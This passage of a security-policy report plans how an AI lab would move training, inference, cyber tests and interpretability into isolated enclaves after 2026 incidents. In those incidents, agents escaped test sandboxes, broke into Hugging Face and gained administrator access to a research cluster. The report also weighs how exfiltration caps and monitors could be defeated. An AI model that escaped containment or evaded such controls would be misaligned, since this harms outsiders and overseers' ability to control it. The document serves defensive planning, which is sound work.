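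On October 1, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning training and internal use of its frontier models, after adding safeguards. The order in which it restarted individual projects isn't public. Three weeks later, KSL reports, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. The end of a pause is therefore poor evidence that an environment is secure, though the findings don't prove that OpenAI restarted too early, since no large system is free of flaws. Condon reports that OpenAI expects to have to pause again.

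### Training on a stored copy of the web

Some of the lost work has not resumed. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated October 23, says that its most advanced models now train with a stored copy of the web instead of live internet access. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that the restriction will stay until stronger security exists, and that Anthropic recently cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

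The training run that failed on September 20 was already supposed to use a stored copy. OpenAI has since made offline training the rule and strengthened the barriers around it. Kitson says complete isolation still isn't practical because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections. An authorizing official should ask for a list of those connections, since each is a possible exception to the claim that the environment is offline.

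A stored copy of the web should be good enough for teaching a model to search for documents and read them. It is much less useful for tasks that depend on a website responding, such as filling in a form or following an event as it develops. Researchers who want to study those skills have to create imitation websites, which take time to build and may lack the awkward details that make real ones difficult. But a stored copy stays the same between runs, so if a new model scores higher than an old one, researchers can rule out that someone posted the answers online in between.

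Checking the new barriers also took computing power. Kitson reports that OpenAI's strongest models tried to break out of the environment in tests that used hundreds of billions of tokens, and that they found real weaknesses. As a rough comparison, Asad and Grunseid's eight-chip server produced about 2,500 tokens a second, so a thousand such servers would produce 300 billion tokens in about a day and a half. OpenAI's models probably run more slowly, but much of the total may be text that the agents read, which takes less computing than text they write. Even with these uncertainties, a large lab has enough computing power for this kind of check, which would use far less than an eleven-day halt would lose.

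### What an offline test can get wrong

An offline test may understate what a model can do, because the model can't look up documentation or read about recently discovered flaws. AISI allowed internet access in its cyber tests for this reason.

In such tests, a success is stronger evidence than a failure. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a model that completes a task has conclusively shown it can do at least that much, but that it is unclear how far a result carries over to a different setting. A lab therefore has good reason to worry if a model breaks into a simulated network offline, while a failure shows only that the model failed with those tools and without the internet. A company that uses an offline failure as a reason to release a model is relying on the weaker evidence.

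Slower hardware can have a similar effect. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's July 2026 warning that tests that use less computing power may understate cyber risk, because models do better with more. Suppose a lab gives each agent ten hours, and protected chips run a third slower. The agent then does only two-thirds as much reasoning, and its score may fall even though the model is the same. Setting the limit in tokens instead of hours avoids this.

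An offline test can also overstate ability. If staff load exactly the tools a task requires, they give the model a hint that a real attacker wouldn't get. A simulated network may also have fewer distractions than a real one and no one defending it. Live access doesn't guarantee an accurate score either, because an agent may look for the answers online, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

A lab can estimate the error from testing offline by using a model that is safe to connect to the internet. It would run the same harmless tasks once with the live web and once with a stored copy, and publish both scores. If the model solved 50 of 100 tasks online and 42 offline, the offline test would have missed about a sixth of what the model could do online. This correction might not hold for a stronger model, which could make better use of the internet or need it less, but it would still be more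 informative than an offline score alone.

A few tests measure skills that require a live internet connection, and the lab has to decide case by case whether to allow one. The trade outlet CyberScoop reports that OpenAI plans to review the conditions for stopping a test and how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access.

### Does weak security cost more?

Supporters of stricter controls can point out that all three pauses followed security failures. If the environments had not failed, the researchers would have kept working. Counting only the pauses also leaves out much of the time lost to failures. OpenAI informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to KSL, and its staff had to review past activity to find those cases. Anthropic had to scan hundreds of millions of transcripts.

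An eleven-day halt uses up as much working time as a 5 percent slowdown over 220 days. A control that slowed work by 5 percent would therefore save as much research time as it used if it prevented one such halt every seven months, even before counting any harm to outsiders. If the halt lasted six days, the control would have to prevent one every four months.

A halt in research is a reason to adopt a control only if the control would have prevented it. Confidential computing protects weights from theft, but it would not have stopped an agent that reached the internet through a gap in the network filtering. The controls relevant to the 2026 failures, such as blocking connections by default and checking that the block works, use almost no computing power, so it makes little sense to reject them because encryption is slow. Their main drawback is that researchers can't do some of their work offline.

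The argument is also weak because companies choose whether to pause. A company that ignored its alerts would lose no research time, as long as nobody outside noticed. OpenAI's September halt began because its monitors caught the agent, so better monitoring will probably cause more pauses at first. An official who judged a lab by its days of uninterrupted research would be rewarding it for monitoring less.

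Adding a control does not guarantee that it will prevent failures. OpenAI had already rebuilt parts of its environment after July and was using a stored copy of the web for the run that failed in September. The pauses are good evidence that failures seriously disrupt research, but weak evidence of how many failures a particular control would prevent.

### Nobody seems to have counted the research

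A lab could settle much of this by publishing its research output before and after it tightened security, but it is not clear that any lab has done so. EconoTimes, KSL and Kitson give dates and safeguards for OpenAI's changes, but not how many experiments the company ran before and after, or how much longer each one took. Labs may have such figures internally, but there is still no public answer to Volkov and colleagues' question of whether secure conditions cut productivity by 20 percent or by a factor of ten.

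A simple before-and-after comparison would also be hard to interpret, because AI tools are changing how fast researchers work. Output might rise after a lab tightened its security even if the controls slowed everyone down. The lab would learn more by moving similar teams into the hardened environment at different times and comparing those that had moved with those still waiting. It could record the number of completed experiments, the typical time from writing a change to seeing its result, and the experiments that researchers dropped because the environment didn't allow them. The lab would have to make a deliberate effort to record the dropped experiments, because they don't appear in the cluster's logs.

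## Which workloads to move first

No government regime ranks AI workloads by how urgently a lab should secure them. Control baselines depend on how sensitive the information is, and design documents for AI data centers describe a finished layout but not the order in which to build it. A lab with one shared cluster has to infer which workloads to move first from the guidance those documents give on each kind of work.

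RAND (2024) comes closest to a list of workloads. It names five environments in which a model needs protection: training, research on large trained models, internal use, service to customers over the internet, and installations that another organization runs. It doesn't rank them, and because it is concerned with theft, it has no separate entry for tests in which a model attacks something.

### Scoring eight workloads

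The scores below run from 0 to 2 and answer five questions:

- Full weights: does the job run on machines that hold the whole model (2), or does it only send requests to a model elsewhere (1)?
- Outside action: does the model use tools to attack something (2), use them for routine work (1), or at most produce text (0)?
- Sensitivity: how much harm could someone do with the inputs and results, leaving aside the weights that the job loads?
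- Code changes: do people change the code daily (2), weekly (1) or less often (0)?
- Live internet: does the work regularly need it (2), will a stored copy or preloaded tools usually do (1), or neither (0)?

| Workload | Full weights | Outside action | Sensitivity | Code changes | Live internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight storage | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Internal inference | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
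| Cyber tests with tool-using agents | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Biological and chemical tests | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning with safeguards removed | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Interpretability | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Large training runs | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary experiments | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Internal inference means running a finished model for staff and their programs. Interpretability is the study of a model's inner workings. Ordinary experiments are everyday research on small or harmless models, including those that an AI agent designs and runs.

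The scores in the first column are based mostly on sources. Thiergart and colleagues list training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability as work that needs direct access to weights. Anthropic explains in a paper on confidential inference that running a model requires this access because the arithmetic uses the actual value of every weight involved. Most of the other scores are judgments about a typical lab. A biological test in which the model operates design software or orders materials should score at least 1 for outside action.

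Cyber tests get only a 1 for full weights because the model runs on AI chips while its commands run in a separate sandbox that doesn't need the weights. A lab that runs both on the same machine should score itself 2 and separate them before doing anything else on this list.

Adding up each row would be a mistake. The first three columns measure danger and the last two measure how hard the work is to move, so a high total could reflect either danger or difficulty. Weight storage has the lowest total in the table, even though a thief would probably target it first.

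### Two fears, two orders

A lab that mainly fears theft can rank workloads by the first column and break ties in favor of those whose code rarely changes. A lab that mainly fears a model acting outside its test can rank them by the second column. Training and ordinary experiments tie there, and the lab can put training first of the two because it involves the lab's most capable models.

| Place | Theft order | Escape order |
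|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weight storage, internal inference | Cyber tests |
| 2 | Fine-tuning, large training runs | Large training runs |
| 3 | Interpretability | Ordinary experiments |
| 4 | Biological and chemical tests | All others |
| 5 | Cyber tests | |
| 6 | Ordinary experiments | |

The two orders disagree most about cyber tests and weight storage, where the choice matters most. One puts cyber tests first and weight storage near the bottom, and the other reverses them.

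Both orders put biological and chemical tests too late. A cap on outgoing data doesn't protect the answers from these tests, which are short enough to fit under it. The tests also score 0 on both measures of difficulty, so a lab can move them early whichever threat it fears most.

### Evidence for starting with storage and inference

RAND supports moving storage first. It considers it critical to gather all copies of the weights onto a few controlled systems, because many other protections depend on this. It also warns that a thief can use a less secure copy even if the rest of a lab's security is excellent.

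The case for inference as the first real workload is more indirect. Nevo proposes small government pilot facilities that can run models but not train them from scratch, so that engineers can solve design problems before anyone builds at full scale. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) describe a design exercise for an AI data center that a hostile state wants to steal from or sabotage. They chose fixed software, no networking, few people on site, and intermittent operation that tolerates delays. They also concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose facility has limited benefit. Their slides give little of the reasoning, but a finished model that answers requests fits such a facility much better than research code that changes every day.

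There is also a precedent. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported in August that its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year, was running OpenAI's o3 model for national security research. Three nuclear weapons laboratories share the machine, as Los Alamos had planned in January. According to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov, researchers had spent Venado's first year on subjects such as materials, disease and the power grid. So the laboratory tested the machine on open science, moved it to the classified network, and then ran a finished model on it. This is weaker evidence for a private lab, which may not be able to take its only cluster offline. Los Alamos was also using the model as a research tool, not testing whether it was dangerous.

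The theft-based order has a large exception for models that a company already sells access to. Under RAND's SL5 benchmark, weights stay on an isolated network except when they serve customers. A copy of a model already on sale sits on machines reachable from the internet, and securing the research copy does not protect it. The new enclave should therefore go first to unreleased models and to versions without safeguards.

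Interpretability is also an awkward workload to move first. The draft SL5 standard puts it inside the enclave, but the standard describes the finished design rather than the start of a migration. RAND would let staff access weights through functions the security team has reviewed, through free-form code with a limit on total output, or on an isolated network in a controlled room. It notes that popular interpretability and debugging software fits none of these options because it gives the user the full weights. Researchers would have to rewrite their tools or work in the controlled room.

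The output limit also needs more care than RAND's examples suggest. One example allows each approved researcher 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. A compressed copy of a one-terabyte model might take up 250 gigabytes. One researcher would need almost 21 years to take it out, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need five months. RAND's other example, a total limit below 1 percent of the model's size per year, would allow less than 10 gigabytes a year, which 50 researchers could use up within six days at that rate. A lab should set the total limit first and then divide it among its researchers.

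### Evidence for starting with the cyber tests

The incidents of 2026 are the main argument for ordering workloads by escape risk. In the cases with known details, models harmed or endangered outsiders during tests and training, and there is no public sign that anyone stole weights from those environments. A lab that spent the first half of 2026 moving its storage would not have addressed its most urgent problem.

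Moving the cyber tests away also protects the model weights. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents turned back to the company's own network after breaking into Hugging Face, and by July 19 they had full administrator access to a research cluster that supported its virtual machines. If a cluster also stores weights, an agent with that access might reach them.

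Thiergart and colleagues leave AI-run experiments outside the enclave but keep them behind the air gap, so their design is compatible with moving agents early. Midway through a migration, a lab may have an enclave but no air gap around everything else, so its agents would still be running on the old cluster with the old connections. If the lab built the draft's layout one area at a time, starting with the enclave, it would move the agents last.

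OpenAI's plan after the incident raises the minimum protection for all research clusters and adds stricter rules for high-risk work, without choosing a single order. In August the company was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested the new safeguards on smaller ones. Starting small seems right for large training runs, which rank second in both orders but are about the hardest workloads on the list to move.

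The two orders can mostly proceed together because they need different equipment. Weight storage and inference need secure storage and AI chips, while the sandboxes for cyber tests run mainly on ordinary processors. But both need the same security engineers. If a lab has enough engineers for only one project, it should stop the cyber tests, which takes an afternoon, and assign the engineers to storage, because the tests can be delayed but the risk of theft remains as long as copies of the weights exist.

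### A worked migration

Suppose a lab has one shared cluster of 250 servers with eight AI chips each. Its strongest unreleased model takes up one terabyte. A search finds 14 full copies, most made by researchers who wanted faster access. The lab also uses a version without safeguards for dangerous-capability tests. The numbers and deadlines here are invented, and the order is one reasonable reading of the evidence above.

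Before moving any workload, the lab suspends cyber tests on the old cluster and stops people from making new copies of the weights. RAND's SL3 benchmark requires several people, including a senior executive such as the security chief, to approve each full copy. Adopting that rule costs almost nothing and keeps the number of copies from growing from 14 to, say, 20 during the project.

The lab sets aside 30 servers as an enclave for model weights and buys a rack of ordinary machines for a separate test zone. The draft SL5 standard doesn't settle whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, so a lab that might aim for SL5 later should choose a room it can extend. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds that building security in at the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later.

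One team builds the accounts, logging, software checks and network boundary for both zones, and later workloads inherit these controls. The two zones should share the design and the assessment but run separate services. If both fetched software from the same server, the lab would recreate the weakness that OpenAI's agents exploited.

Under a test-only authorization, the authorizing official allows 30 days of trials with a model that anyone can already download. This model should be about as large as the real one so that staff can realistically test speed and memory. Staff try to open an outside web page from each kind of machine, and they switch off logging to see whether jobs stop. They also try to smuggle out a large dummy file, since control SC-7(10) requires regular tests of this kind. If the trial runs out of time, the official can extend it, but nobody may load the real model to meet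 a deadline.

During a two-week parallel run, staff send the same requests to the old and new inference services and compare answers, speed and errors. The extra copy of the model increases the risk of theft while the run lasts, so the run needs a fixed end date. For the cyber tests, staff compare the old and new sandboxes using only the harmless model, because running the dangerous one in the old environment would repeat the original mistake.

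Under the rollback plan, staff return to the old inference service if the new one fails during those two weeks. If the test zone fails, they stop the tests and do not go back to the old sandbox. The plan should state this in advance and name the person who may approve a restart, to avoid a quick restart like OpenAI's in July.

Once the new service works and staff have restored the model from its backup at least once, they delete every copy except the working one and an encrypted backup. Searching by file name or size may miss compressed copies. Staff should also check saved training checkpoints, servers' local disks, old backups and any copies held by partners, since the Mistral leak reportedly began with a partner's copy. Where the old copies are encrypted, destroying the keys is faster than overwriting the disks and also works on backups that are hard to reach. It fails if someone has kept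 a decrypted copy, so a second search a month later is worthwhile.

The table shows when each workload moves.

| Wave | Workload | Destination | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Weight storage | Enclave | The test-only trial ends without an open fault in the boundary |
| First | Internal inference | Enclave | Storage works, and the official signs a full authorization |
| First | Cyber tests | Test zone | No sandbox can reach an outside page, and someone has solved each task or set a time limit for it |
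| First | Biological and chemical tests | Test zone | Inference in the enclave answers requests reliably |
| Second | Fine-tuning with safeguards removed | Enclave | Inference has run for a month with no unexplained outgoing traffic |
| Second | Interpretability | Enclave | Reviewers clear a typical code change within two hours |
| Outside for now | Large training runs | Old cluster, with its internet access removed | The lab orders its next cluster, or expects a run to produce a model that belongs in the enclave |
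| Outside | Ordinary experiments | Old cluster | An experiment starts to use a model that belongs in the enclave |

The first tests to move into the enclave need a version of the model without safeguards, but the lab can't make one there until fine-tuning has moved too. The lab should copy its existing version into the enclave, delete the original, and make no new ones until then. If a test needs a new version sooner, the lab should move fine-tuning earlier rather than make that version on the old cluster, where the most dangerous weights would have the least protection.

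Interpretability researchers will probably wait longest. In the meantime, the lab could give them the locked-down laptops that Volkov and colleagues suggest, which work only as a screen and keyboard for a remote machine and have no USB ports or printing. An employee could still photograph the screen, but couldn't copy a terabyte of data that way. For an urgent project, a single server in a locked room with no network would meet RAND's third option, under which RAND would limit access to 50 people.

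Ordinary experiments can stay where they are as long as the models are harmless. RAND's description of the research environment also leaves out work on smaller models. Experiments run by the lab's strongest model belong on the test zone's confined machines, whatever they study, because that model is itself the hazard.

Leaving large training runs outside the enclave is the weakest part of this plan. A run produces full weights on the old cluster for weeks before anyone knows how dangerous the finished model is. Removing internet access helps against both hazards, and the lab should guard the checkpoints as strictly as it can. It should also keep room in the enclave for one more model. Nevo suggests that pilot facilities could house models in an emergency if they turn out after training to need protection, and OpenAI had to quarantine the weights of its research model after the July incident.

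### Stalled projects and false progress

Some engineers will object to putting cyber tests in the first wave because they need special tools and tend to require exceptions, and a project that begins with its hardest case may never finish. RAND partly supports this view, since it generally advises labs to get one level of protection working well before paying for the next. But it also advises labs in a hurry to start early on measures that take a long time.

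The objection is much more convincing for large training runs than for cyber tests. A sandbox with no outside connection is not difficult to build. Deciding which tests need the internet takes time, but the lab can leave those tests out at first. If 40 of its 50 cyber tests work with preloaded tools, it can move those 40 and keep the other 10 suspended. The official then reviews 10 specific requests instead of a general claim that cyber research needs the internet.

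The opposite objection is that a lab will move whatever is easy and announce that it is nearly done. It could move storage, inference and biological tests while agents with hacking tools still ran on the old cluster. The lab could then report that it had moved three of eight workloads, or perhaps most of its computing time, but neither figure would measure the remaining danger.

Two other numbers would be harder to game: how many full copies of protected weights exist outside the enclave, and how many test runs in the past week had any direct or indirect route to the internet. The lab in the example starts with 14 copies. Suspending the cyber tests should bring the second number to zero on the first day, as long as staff check for indirect routes. An official who sees both numbers every week would notice if moving the easy workloads had changed neither.

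### Transfers between zones

Moving only some workloads creates new traffic between the test zone and the enclave. An agent's requests and the model's answers, which used to stay on one cluster, now cross that boundary, and someone who controls the path may not need to attack either side. This is a good objection to moving in stages, and only moving everything at once, as Los Alamos did with Venado, fully resolves it. A lab with a single cluster can at least keep the number of paths small and know what each one carries.

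| What crosses | Direction | How it should cross |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Old cluster to enclave, once per model | Encrypted disk, carried by two people |
| Research code | Old cluster to enclave | One-way link, after review and signing |
| Requests and answers | Test zone to enclave and back | Text only, over a slow link |
| Test tools | Outside to test zone | One-way link, after screening |
| Scores and selected answers | Test zone to office | A person reads them first |

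The weights are probably the easiest part to handle, though they look like the biggest problem. A 10-gigabit link could carry the terabyte into the enclave in about 13 minutes. If the link works in both directions and someone leaves it in place afterward, it could carry the model out just as fast. A disk avoids this risk, but staff have to account for it and erase it so that it doesn't become the fifteenth copy of the weights.

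Requests and answers need a permanent link, so its capacity matters. If each agent's model writes 50 words a second, 400 agents could share the 1 megabit per second link that the draft standard uses as an example, which is plenty for this lab. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing the model's reasoning text before an answer leaves the enclave. If nine-tenths of what the model writes is reasoning, ten times as many agents could share the link. But any monitor that reads the reasoning would then have to run inside the enclave.

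They also suggest that the strongest model could send out only a general plan for an experiment and let a weaker model in the wider network carry it out. This saves capacity and keeps the strongest model away from tools, but it is riskier during a migration. On a half-migrated cluster, the weaker model might have internet access, which would give a harmful plan a way to reach the outside. The lab should reserve this arrangement for the test zone.

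Material screened early in the project may need checking again. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to record which version of the screening software examined each piece of incoming data, so that they can rescan it when the software improves. If someone finds a screening fault after the first wave of a migration, the lab can also use this record to trace what came through instead of emptying the enclave.

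Each wave reopens the boundary to new code, accounts and disks. This is a reason to move in two waves instead of eight separate steps, even if some teams are ready early. It is also a reason to give every temporary path an owner and an end date, and to have the boundary equipment close it automatically on that date, since people are unlikely to report a connection that still works.
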